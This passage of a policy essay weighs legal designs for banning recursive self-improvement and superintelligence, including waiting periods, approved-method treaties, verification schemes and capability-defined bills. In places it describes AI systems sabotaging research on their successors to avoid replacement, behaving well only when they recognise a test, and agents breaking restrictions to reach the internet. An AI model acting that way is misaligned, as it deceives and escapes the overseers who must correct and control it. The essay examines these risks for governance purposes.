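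Clymer and colleagues offer more exact definitions. A laboratory crosses their first threshold when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering, meaning that losing the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The comparison is easy to understand, but no company will carry it out, so a regulator would have to rely on estimates.

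Clymer and colleagues' second threshold concerns speed. Agents cross it if they can quickly, for example within a year, become capable of disrupting key government institutions or causing tens of millions of deaths, using less than 100 times the training compute used at the frontier and no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills. The paper calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and this one would make a poor legal trigger, because the best proof that a system had crossed it would be the event the law was meant to prevent. Clymer and colleagues want developers to have safeguards ready before agents cross the thresholds, including tools to detect agents misusing compute, and security good enough to prevent the theft of models.

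Governments mostly lack the information that any of these lines would require. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan House bill from Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would let federal evaluators request companies' own figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. The bill forbids nothing, but lawmakers could later use the figures to set a threshold for a ban.

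### What a waiting period would buy

Amodei's proposal sets a waiting period, so no one has to decide which research is too automated. The version for legislation would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable frontier model to enhance future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic's own rule covers "the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in full in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic describes it as an experiment, and Amodei has said that the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

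A delay of this sort has little effect while each generation takes many months, but a much larger one once the process speeds up. It limits how often a company can put a better model to work on the next one, to about 26 times a year with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. In the earlier example of ten generations, the last five together took about three weeks. A 90-day wait before each would stretch that to more than 15 months if no other work went on during the waits.

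Other work would continue. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Lifland stresses that all the figures are highly uncertain.

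Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that even if six more generations separated today's Claude from a system that Anthropic could no longer stop, the waits would add only 84 days. They would add that much only if no useful work happened during them. In practice, a company would keep working with its previous model, which probably helps explain why Lifland's estimates are even lower.

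The rule also has a loophole in when the delay starts. Developers test and use unfinished versions of a model during training, and they may continue to train it after release. If the delay starts only when training ends, a company could use a nearly finished model for research before then. A law could close this gap by counting from the first version that passed a capability test, but the delay would then depend on another measurement.

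After the delay, the company may use the model as it likes. A delay alone would therefore permit even full RSI, only more slowly, unless the agency found a reason to extend it. That falls short of Amodei's own aim of preventing full RSI. Amodei nevertheless rejects a pause on development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Ban RSI also prefers a treaty, but argues that somebody has to act first.

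### Why a ban on a use may outlast a ban on a design

If a company replaced its transformers with a brain-inspired design and trained it with evolution strategies, a ban on neuralese or on RL might no longer apply, and legislators would have to find out what the new system was before they could amend the law. Under Ban RSI's rule, a regulator would still ask whether the system was stronger than the 2026 baseline and whether the company was using it for AI research. Amodei's waiting period would also still apply. Neither rule depends on how the model works, so a new architecture would not by itself exempt a project.

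Such a rule would also apply while the new design was being developed, if the company used a stronger model to help. Legislators wouldn't have to predict the next paradigm, because they would be restricting one of the ways companies might find it. But human researchers could still invent it using permitted tools, and the resulting system could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to RSI.

The advantage is smaller if a new design makes the other parts of the rule hard to apply. A system that learned continuously, changing its weights as it worked, would have no separate generations, so it would be unclear when a waiting period should begin. A program that was very good at designing neural networks but bad at everything else might score low on a general index and stay below Ban RSI's threshold. Banning a use avoids the need to name architectures, but it requires measuring capability and deciding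 what counts as AI research, which are also difficult.

### Whether AI would want to improve itself

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the focus on self-improvement is misplaced. Most accounts of the danger assume that a capable system pursuing a goal would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib replies that a more capable successor could threaten the original system for the same reasons that advanced AI could threaten people. (Salib uses words like "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how such a system would act.)

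The argument depends on whether a system could ensure that its successor shared its goals. Imagine an AI that earns reward for each paper clip it makes. If it builds a better AI with a copy of that reward, the new system gets credit only for its own clips and competes with the original for steel. The two could share a single score instead, but training often instils a goal that only correlated with reward during training. The original might have learned to value bending metal, and its successor to value casting it. In one experiment that Salib cites, an agent trained to open chests in a world with few keys learned to gather keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

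Salib then considers the order in which AI would acquire the relevant abilities. Most people can understand why a more powerful AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved the problem of giving AI reliably safe goals. If AI develops these abilities in the same order, systems of roughly human ability would recognise the risk and decline to improve themselves until they could do it safely. Salib predicts that progress would then level off, "at least if the AIs have any say". In that case, regulators who had concentrated on self-improvement would have diverted effort from preventing cyberattacks, deception and AI-designed weapons.

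The obvious reply is that AI may have no say. In RSI as companies now practise it, people assign the research, supply the chips and decide whether to train the result. Salib concedes that people might push AI to superhuman levels themselves, including by running millions of human-level systems together, and that they might improve AI using narrow tools with no awareness of their own goals, which Salib calls "a serious danger". Amodei's account of progress since the summer of 2026 also describes AI speeding up research at its developers' direction. Salib's objection is therefore strongest against a law aimed at systems that improve themselves on their own initiative, and weak against one that limits how companies use their models.

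If Salib is right that AI systems could have reason to prevent their own replacement, supporters of a ban can also argue that a system told to build its replacement might do the work badly on purpose. Salib suggests that such systems could corrupt data, add bugs to code and produce false results that lead researchers to dead ends. Clymer and colleagues warn of similar sabotage and advise developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust the AI. Ban RSI's exception for safety research would need a similar condition, because it would let companies give their strongest models the work in which a false result could do the most harm.

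## The case for allowing only approved methods

A ban on named methods permits every method it does not name, including those nobody has invented yet. An approved list reverses this default. Anyone who invents a new method must get permission before using it, so legislators don't have to predict what will be invented.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this idea into a full draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their text closely follows the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but only theirs includes an approved list.

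### How the list would work

Before a medium-sized training run, a developer would give the Coalition Technical Body, a new international organisation, all its code, access to its data, and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the code used only techniques on the list of approved techniques, and either country could refuse permission. To guard against methods nobody foresaw, the agreement would forbid every run above 10²⁴ operations (10²³ for further training of an existing model). Runs below 10²² would need no permission and would not have to follow the list.

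Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* also requires developers to report medium-sized runs, but a run counts as approved if the inspectors don't respond within 30 days, unless they have asked for more time. Under the MIRI agreement, a run cannot start until inspectors from both countries have approved it in writing.

Both drafts define "methods used to create frontier models" very broadly. The phrase covers architectures, optimisers (the rules for adjusting weights), tokenizers (which split text into tokens), ways of choosing or generating data, ways of dividing work among chips, and training algorithms, including those for RL. It also covers future methods. It excludes anything that does not change a model's weights, such as prompting and, presumably, most scaffolds.

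In the earlier example of a ban on RL for agents, a competitor escaped by training its profit-seeking business agent with evolution strategies. With an approved list, nobody would have to decide whether evolution strategies count as RL. If they were not on the list, the competitor could not use them in a medium-sized run. The student with a tiny game-playing network would need no permission. The company that started the project is a harder case, because RL is an established technique and the list would probably include it. A developer can build a dangerous agent with a familiar method, so here the agreement relies on its compute limits and on inspectors refusing approval.

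### Why the agreement also restricts research

Limits on training runs would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues put the usual reduction at a factor of three each year, and credit the transformer alone with a factor of 7.2. At that yearly rate, matching the largest model that the agreement permits would take a hundredth of the computation after a little over four years, and a developer could then do it without permission. The pace may be much faster. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the MIRI Technical Governance Team analysed how quickly developers learn to match earlier models with less computation. At a factor of 60 a year, the hundredfold reduction would take less than 14 months.

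Both drafts therefore restrict research as well. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* lists five categories:

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models
- decentralised training, or training designed for consumer hardware
- "paradigms beyond machine learning"
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- the design of better AI chips

The MIRI agreement is narrower, covering improvements to general-purpose training only if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed. It covers research into other paradigms only if it would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Its notes mention brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and older rule-based AI as fields that might need restricting later.

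This narrowing spares a lot of harmless work, but it brings back part of the problem the approved list was supposed to solve. Under the MIRI text, only medium-sized training is banned unless approved, while research is legal unless it falls into a restricted category. Someone therefore has to recognise that an unfamiliar paradigm leads towards superintelligence before the ban can stop it. The book's treaty avoids this by restricting all unfamiliar paradigms in advance, including any that don't lead towards superintelligence.

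Restricted research is either controlled or banned. Controlled research may continue if governments monitor it and make it available for review. Nobody may conduct banned research, and countries must not assist it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, assigns research to these categories and can redraw them. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the Coalition Technical Body can immediately change the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days. After that, the change needs approval from the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China.

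This is much faster than amending a law, which is an advantage over an ordinary ban on named techniques. But the two governments' vetoes also apply to the approved list, so either could block a new method, even a harmless one invented by its rival.

### How inspectors would find out which method a developer used

Finished weights reveal little about how a developer trained them, so inspectors would mainly need to read the code. Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and considers reviews of training code especially valuable. Developers might secretly work out a new method on a few hidden chips, but they would want a large cluster to get the full benefit. If governments monitored all large clusters, the method would show up in the code the developers submitted there.

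An AI system could do much of the reading and tell inspectors only that a program contained a new training algorithm, without revealing the company's other secrets. The inspectors would have to trust that the system was competent and that nobody could trick it, and they would need evidence that the code under review was the code the chips had run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that last problem into confirming that each declared use of the chips happened as described and confirming that there were no undeclared uses. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job to see whether they got the same result, then check whether all the declared jobs together accounted for the data centre's computing power. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, but they expect that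 the three that depend on chips or attached devices will remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress.

The other three ways are whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work, which governments could begin sooner. An engineer who worked on a training run can explain what was new about it, which measuring electricity use would not reveal. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors interview staff, and to an American financial regulator that gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. There are also few people to watch, since the MIRI agreement estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

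A ban would be hardest to enforce against small experiments. Scher cites an investigation of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open models, which found that about half the algorithmic innovations in them had taken less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret group would struggle to identify the good ones but could still make some progress. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort devoted to frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative.

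Scher (2025), in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, described verification of the research ban as one of the plan's weak points and warned that it would become much harder if AI did most of the research. Inspectors could no longer rely on tracking a few thousand people and would have to find out whether anyone, anywhere, was running a capable model on AI research problems. AI is closer to doing most of the research now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's model research and development.

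### What the chips can reveal

Sensors on the chips could help inspectors decide when to ask for the code. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single AI chip and sorted its work into training, inference (running a model that already exists) and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. This method can help check an operator's declaration that it does no training, but it can't show whether training uses an approved method, because runs with different algorithms all count as training. Scher (2026) likewise warns that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce with this kind of classification than a simple ban on training.

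RL makes even the broad classification difficult, because most RL training time goes into generating trial answers rather than adjusting the weights, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes. Generating these answers is much the same work as answering customers, and developers typically use the same software for both, according to *Jet-RL* (2026). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run in which a small group of machines updated the weights while a larger group generated the answers. An inspector who measured one machine from the larger group might reasonably conclude that it was serving customers.

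Gargiulo and Kulp's training examples did not include RL, so their 97% figure does not show how well the method would handle it. An inspector with better access could still look for differences between RL and serving customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that customers send requests at unpredictable times to a model that usually stays fixed, whereas an RL program launches its own batches of tasks, often repeats them, and keeps changing the model. Records of the tasks and model versions would show these differences more directly than electricity use would.

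*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may stop having clearly different signatures as they converge. Under an approved list, chip monitoring therefore works best as a check on what developers declare. If chips appear to be running training when the operator has declared only inference, inspectors know where to investigate, but they still need the code or a knowledgeable witness to identify the method.

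### How a new method could still escape

Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that new capabilities or development methods could make the agreement less effective. They are especially concerned about sudden major innovations, which could arrive with little warning. They also expect paradigms other than deep learning to need far less computation than today's, and say the agreement "would not be robust" to the success of such paradigms.

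The approved list applies only to runs large enough to require permission. If someone found a way to build brain-like AI on modest hardware, the decisive run might be too small to qualify. The agreement also allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The research ban would then be the only obstacle, and according to the agreement's notes, work on alternative paradigms might involve just a few people with commonly available equipment. Reversing the default therefore works well only against new methods that need a lot of computation.

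A developer could also improve a system without training it, by using better prompts, better scaffolds or more computation during use. These leave the weights unchanged, so they fall outside the drafts' definition of a method. The MIRI agreement provides for tests that would help reveal such gains, and its notes give the example of a new way of prompting that makes an old model much better at something dangerous. Discovering such a gain would not put the model back under control, especially if its owner had already released the weights.

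The proposal's main reply is that governments should act early. The agreement would control training and leave the use of existing models mostly alone. The proposal said in 2025 that those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence, but that more invasive controls on use would become necessary once AI could substantially automate its own development. Companies have since moved considerably closer to that point, so a government adopting the agreement today would probably need those controls too. The Coalition Technical Body could revise many of the agreement's details, but it could not make an existing model less capable.

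### The trouble with saying what is new

Engineers make small changes from each training run to the next, such as altering the mixture of data, the size of the layers or the way they filter text. Under the drafts' definition, each of these changes could count as a new method, so the regulator has to decide how precisely to describe the approved ones. A developer could use a broad entry such as "reinforcement learning" to cover a radically better RL algorithm, but if the entry specifies one algorithm with exact settings, nearly every run will need a separate ruling.

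Both drafts let inspectors approve a set of small changes before a run begins, which would save a lot of paperwork. But twelve changes that each made training 10% more efficient would together make it about three times as efficient, which is a normal year's progress by the drafts' estimate. A regulator would have to judge the combined effect of the changes as well as each one.

Scher's 2026 paper leaves open which research governments should forbid. It proposes that reviewers look for "novel methods of relevance", so they would have to decide both whether a method was new and whether it mattered. It also acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. To handle this, the MIRI agreement would have a permanent body rule on borderline questions and adjust the categories as it learns. That seems workable for a moderate number of cases, but thousands of future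 rulings would determine what the ban actually covers.

### Costs to useful work and safety research

An approved list restricts some harmless work by design. A hospital that wanted to train a medium-sized model to read scans, using an unlisted architecture, would need permission even if everyone agreed that the model was harmless. The MIRI agreement is meant to limit the damage by encouraging research on specific applications and allowing exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The book's treaty restricts more research because it covers methods that make AI more efficient to use, which could include a cheaper way of running an existing chatbot.

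Safety research is a more awkward case, because a halt is supposed to give researchers time to make AI safe, and many of the ideas they would want to try are training methods. Scientist AI, for example, would need new training objectives, and so might models that write more informative chains of thought. Small experiments could go ahead if they did not count as banned research. A medium-sized test would need an approved method or an exception, and a frontier-scale test would need an exception.

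The proposal allows exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities that officials consider safe, even above the normal compute limit. But officials would often struggle to decide which research qualified. RL from human preferences, for example, can make an assistant better behaved, but it also makes it more useful. Approving all such work would let capabilities advance as safety research, while refusing it would slow the research that might allow the halt to end.

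### Limits on speech and science

The restrictions on publishing and teaching would face legal challenges in the United States, where the First Amendment protects speech. In the 2025 talk, Scher discussed two cases that might have settled the matter, but neither reached the Supreme Court. The first arose from the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing material about the hydrogen bomb, but it later dropped the case. The second, *Bernstein v. United States*, concerned controls on publishing encryption code. Scher concluded that it remained unclear whether such restrictions would be constitutional.

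Scher tells people who find a ban on AI research unthinkable that it is "only a little crazy", because governments already restrict other dangerous research. International agreements forbid developing biological and chemical weapons, and in 2014 the American government paused funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. A ban on AI research would still be difficult. Scher concedes that governments own nuclear weapons while private companies build AI, and that making AI more powerful makes it both more useful and more dangerous.

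The checks on researchers also have drawbacks. Inspectors might interview people who had done nothing wrong, monitor where they worked and place auditors in their offices. Scher warns in the 2026 paper that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. In the 2025 agreement, Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, since one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence that did what they wanted. They also suggest narrow powers and oversight by several countries. Their argument will be much less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is far away and so sees the surveillance as an immediate harm with a doubtful benefit.

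The ban's own proponents call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about proposing them. They argue that a limit on computation cannot last if algorithms keep improving, so anyone who wants a long halt has to restrict research on algorithms too. A critic can accept that reasoning and still conclude that the drawbacks of a long halt outweigh its benefits.

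The restrictions would also be hard to unwind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that most proposals envisage an eventual end but that how to relax or end an agreement has received little attention. Governments can relax a compute limit simply by raising the number whenever developers meet an agreed condition, whereas with a list they would have to judge each method separately. The MIRI proposal suggests that governments might lift the restrictions after safety researchers had succeeded consistently for several years, which gives regulators a strong reason to be generous with exceptions for safety work.

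## The case for defining the ban by capability or by developer

Rules based on method, including lists of approved methods, require someone to describe the methods and keep the descriptions up to date. Legislators can avoid this by banning dangerous capabilities instead. A system that could disable a country's power grid would be equally dangerous whether its developer trained it with reinforcement learning, evolution strategies or something nobody has invented yet. Alternatively, legislators can regulate every company with the resources to build such a system.

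### Technology neutrality

Lawyers have long debated "technology neutrality", the principle that a law's wording should not depend on a particular technology. Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 was not neutral, because it gave legal effect to electronic signatures made with one technique, public-key cryptography. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 accepts any electronic "sound, symbol, or process" that a person adopts with the intent to sign, so it also covers electronic signing methods invented later.

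In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), Bert-Jaap Koops points out that people use the phrase "technology-neutral" for several aims. They may want the law to regulate effects instead of means, to avoid favouring one technology over another, or to last. Koops also warns that the abstract wording that helps a law last can make its requirements less certain.

Technology neutrality also comes in degrees. Chris Reed's *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) distinguishes laws that are indifferent to technology from laws that regulate one technology but are neutral about how people implement it. The law against murder is the first kind, because it applies whatever the weapon. A ban on superintelligent AI is the second kind, because it applies only to AI but treats every way of building it alike.

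Lyria Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) describes four ways in which law falls behind technology. New conduct may need new rules, it may be unclear how old rules apply, old rules may cover too much or too little, and some may become obsolete. A ban defined by capability should be slow to become obsolete, because "able to disempower humanity" will mean much the same in 2040 as it does now. It does less to reduce uncertainty, since a court would have to decide what a system is able to do.

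In work on the scope of AI regulation, Schuett advises legislators to define the sources of the risks they care about instead of trying to define AI. Depending on the purpose, these may be technical approaches such as RL, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physically interacting with the world. Applications are little help in defining a ban on development, because a general-purpose model has no particular application while it is in training. The choice between technical approaches and capabilities depends on where the danger comes from. Legislators have a reason to name a design if they fear agents that seize control of their reward, and a capability if they fear any system able to outwit people.

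### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent capability-defined proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

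The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). One definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The other covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Neither definition depends on a particular technique, such as transformers or RL.

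The first definition requires a system to exceed people in most domains, which makes it narrower than the one in the summary Sanders and Casar published when they announced the bill on 3 September. The summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, along with systems that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so the earlier wording might have outlawed Astra.

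Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a domain. Suppose a regulator compares a system with people in ten fields, and the system does better in five, including mathematics, which is not most of them. If the regulator then replaces mathematics with algebra, geometry and number theory, and the system does better in all three, it now leads in seven fields out of twelve and is illegal, even though the system itself hasn't changed. The result also depends on whether the people in the comparison are average adults or leading experts.

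The second definition is closer to the harm that worries the sponsors, but nobody could safely test whether a system meets it. Regulators would have to infer the ability to disempower humanity from lesser abilities. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six, as Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of these traits, and even using it only inside a company would count as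 deploying it.

The first trait is the bill's counterpart to a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), but it covers more. Ban RSI's rule would let a company sell a stronger model as long as safeguards stopped people from using it for AI research. Under the bill, the company would break the law by possessing a model with the capacity for AI research, even if customers never used it for that. Regulators would not have to monitor use, but they might have to decide whether a model trained to refuse AI research still "displays" the capacity for it.

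Self-modification shows how hard it is to keep methods out of a list of capabilities. A model that keeps learning while in use changes its own weights, and a coding agent that rewrites its scaffold arguably modifies its own functions. In these cases, self-modification largely describes how the system works.

Before the department exists, the bill would define its pause by the amount of computation used in training. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the European Union's AI Act. It would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

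### Whether the bill bans AI that already exists

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. According to the bill's press release, current models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities match traits on the bill's list. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) only once and does not define it. Yet when an interviewer asked in November how a ban on RSI would work, Casar pointed to this bill.

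Evidence on AI research supports Schlangen's reading. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. The bill does not specify how much of the work a system must do before it "automates" research, so a prosecutor could argue that a quarter is enough.

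"Greatly accelerate" is equally open to interpretation. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Congress could make the trait more precise by borrowing the factor of two, but on Cotra's reading the bill would still cover Anthropic's current models.

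The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, uses more careful terms. It calls the growing delegation of research to AI "AI R&D automation" and describes RSI as full automation with no need for human intervention. The bill's first trait covers AI R&D automation, but a ban on RSI in the Institute's sense would not affect current work, because people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

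Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Before training a model, a developer cannot be sure what it will be able to do, so a prosecutor might accuse almost any company that trained a larger model of ignoring the risk that the model would display a listed trait.

There is a much weaker objection that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. All preventive laws do this, and a law against superintelligence would be of little use if it applied only after the harm.

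The sponsors' public statements suggest they want the law to reach today's most advanced systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites an incident in July in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The announcement also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. Casar has added that the bill would not pause all AI, and that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

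The bill's sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could sometimes repair a model instead of destroying it. Repair is more realistic for some capabilities than for others. A developer might be able to remove much of a model's information about pathogens without making it worse at accounting. But the ability to speed up AI research consists mostly of skill at programming, mathematics and running experiments, so removing it would also remove much of what many customers pay for.

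If the list of traits outlaws every current frontier model, the new department will have very little advanced AI to license. The list needs thresholds if the sponsors want the department to license such models. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against RSI, which might win some Republican support. That bill could leave out the other traits, but it would have to define RSI, which the current bill does not do.

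### Two other bills

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill sponsored by the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, also defines superintelligence by capability. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises it as AI able to work alone for long stretches, think at least as well as people in most fields, and perhaps alter itself to escape human control. A system must meet all of Hawley's conditions to count as superintelligent, but it only has to meet one of Sanders and Casar's definitions. A system that surpassed people at most tasks but could not work alone for long would be superintelligent under the 2026 bill but not under Hawley's. The same is true of a system that could plan humanity's destruction but was mediocre at most other things.

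Hawley's bill can work with a vaguer definition because it does not ban superintelligence. It would require developers of advanced AI to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The programme would assess how likely a system was to become superintelligent or escape human control, and officials would recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days after the law was enacted. If testers misjudge what counts as superintelligence, they can correct the mistake in their next report, whereas someone could go to prison because of a similar mistake under the 2026 bill.

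The two bills also treat a company's internal work differently. Hawley's bill bars a developer that has not cooperated from deploying a system, but defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use an untested model for its own AI research without violating this rule, though it would still have to join the programme.

Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo reported in September 2026. If Britain and the United States adopted different definitions, a company could move a project to whichever country did not count it as superintelligence. The American bill's sponsors want the United States to pursue international agreements, which would need a shared definition to prevent this.

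### What supporters of method rules reply

People who prefer to define a ban by method can accept that capability is what matters but doubt that a regulator can detect it in time. Nobody can test a system before it exists, and an agent that recognises a test may behave well during it.

Tests can also miss an ability without any deception. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A company that later runs the model a million times on similar tasks can expect about 1,000 successes. Better scaffolding built after the test may also raise the success rate. A test that finds no dangerous ability therefore shows only that the testers could not bring one out with the time and tools they had.

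The bill's requirement to submit plans before development partly answers the objection about timing. But officials would have no system to test at that stage, so they would have to judge the plan by its computing budget, data, architecture and training method. Hawley's bill also lets the government ask for details of a model's training and architecture. Under either law, officials would therefore still use methods as evidence and decide which ones were worrying.

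A supporter of capability rules would consider this a reasonable division of labour. Officials could revise their view of RL or a new architecture without waiting for Congress, and a developer could not escape the ban simply by using an unfamiliar technique. But companies would find it harder to know in advance what officials would allow. Method rules do not completely avoid this problem either, since Cohen and colleagues' proposed ban on long-term planning agents also requires regulators to estimate which agents are capable of escaping human control.

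### The costs of neutral wording

Paul Ohm, in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), defends laws that name a technology on the grounds that they go out of date, which forces legislators to debate the subject again. A neutral law can stay in force for decades and cover technologies that nobody considered when it passed, while officials and judges work out the details.

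For example, in 2001 the US Congress widened a surveillance statute about recording dialled telephone numbers to also cover routing and addressing information on the internet. A dialled number is easy to separate from what the caller says, but a web address is harder to separate from content because it can reveal exactly what someone is reading. Much therefore depended on how officials and courts interpreted the new wording.

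A capability-defined AI ban could expand in the same way. If, in 2023, Congress had banned AI systems that can automate AI research, the law would have affected few companies. By late 2026, the same wording could have made the leading models illegal without another vote. Some supporters would consider that a success, because the ban would have begun to apply just as the danger arrived. But Ohm's argument suggests that elected legislators should make such a large decision deliberately.

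The argument is less persuasive for AI than for surveillance. An outdated surveillance law may leave the police without a power for a few years until legislators act, but an outdated ban on dangerous AI may let a company legally build the system the law was meant to prevent, and legislators may not get another chance to stop it. Congress can also arrange regular reviews without naming a technology. Hawley's testing programme, for example, would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A ban on superintelligence could have a compulsory review but no expiry date, so it would stay in force if Congress failed to agree.

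### Regulating the developer

A law that applies to large developers does not need to describe their methods or measure what their models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan would set the threshold at $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research and development, and they argue that spending is a more stable basis for a threshold than any feature of a model. A company that replaced transformers with a brain-inspired design, or moved most of its computation from pre-training to RL, would still have to pay its researchers and buy or rent chips. Spending also includes failed experiments and projects that never reach the public, which a rule about released models would miss.

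California has moved some way in this direction. SB 1047 sought to regulate frontier models, whereas the subject line of its 2025 successor, SB 53, refers to "large developers" (Assembly Privacy Committee, 2025). SB 53, which became law that year, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using a very large amount of computation. Research spending would suit a ban on development better than revenue does, because a laboratory could spend billions of investors' dollars on a dangerous project before it sold anything.

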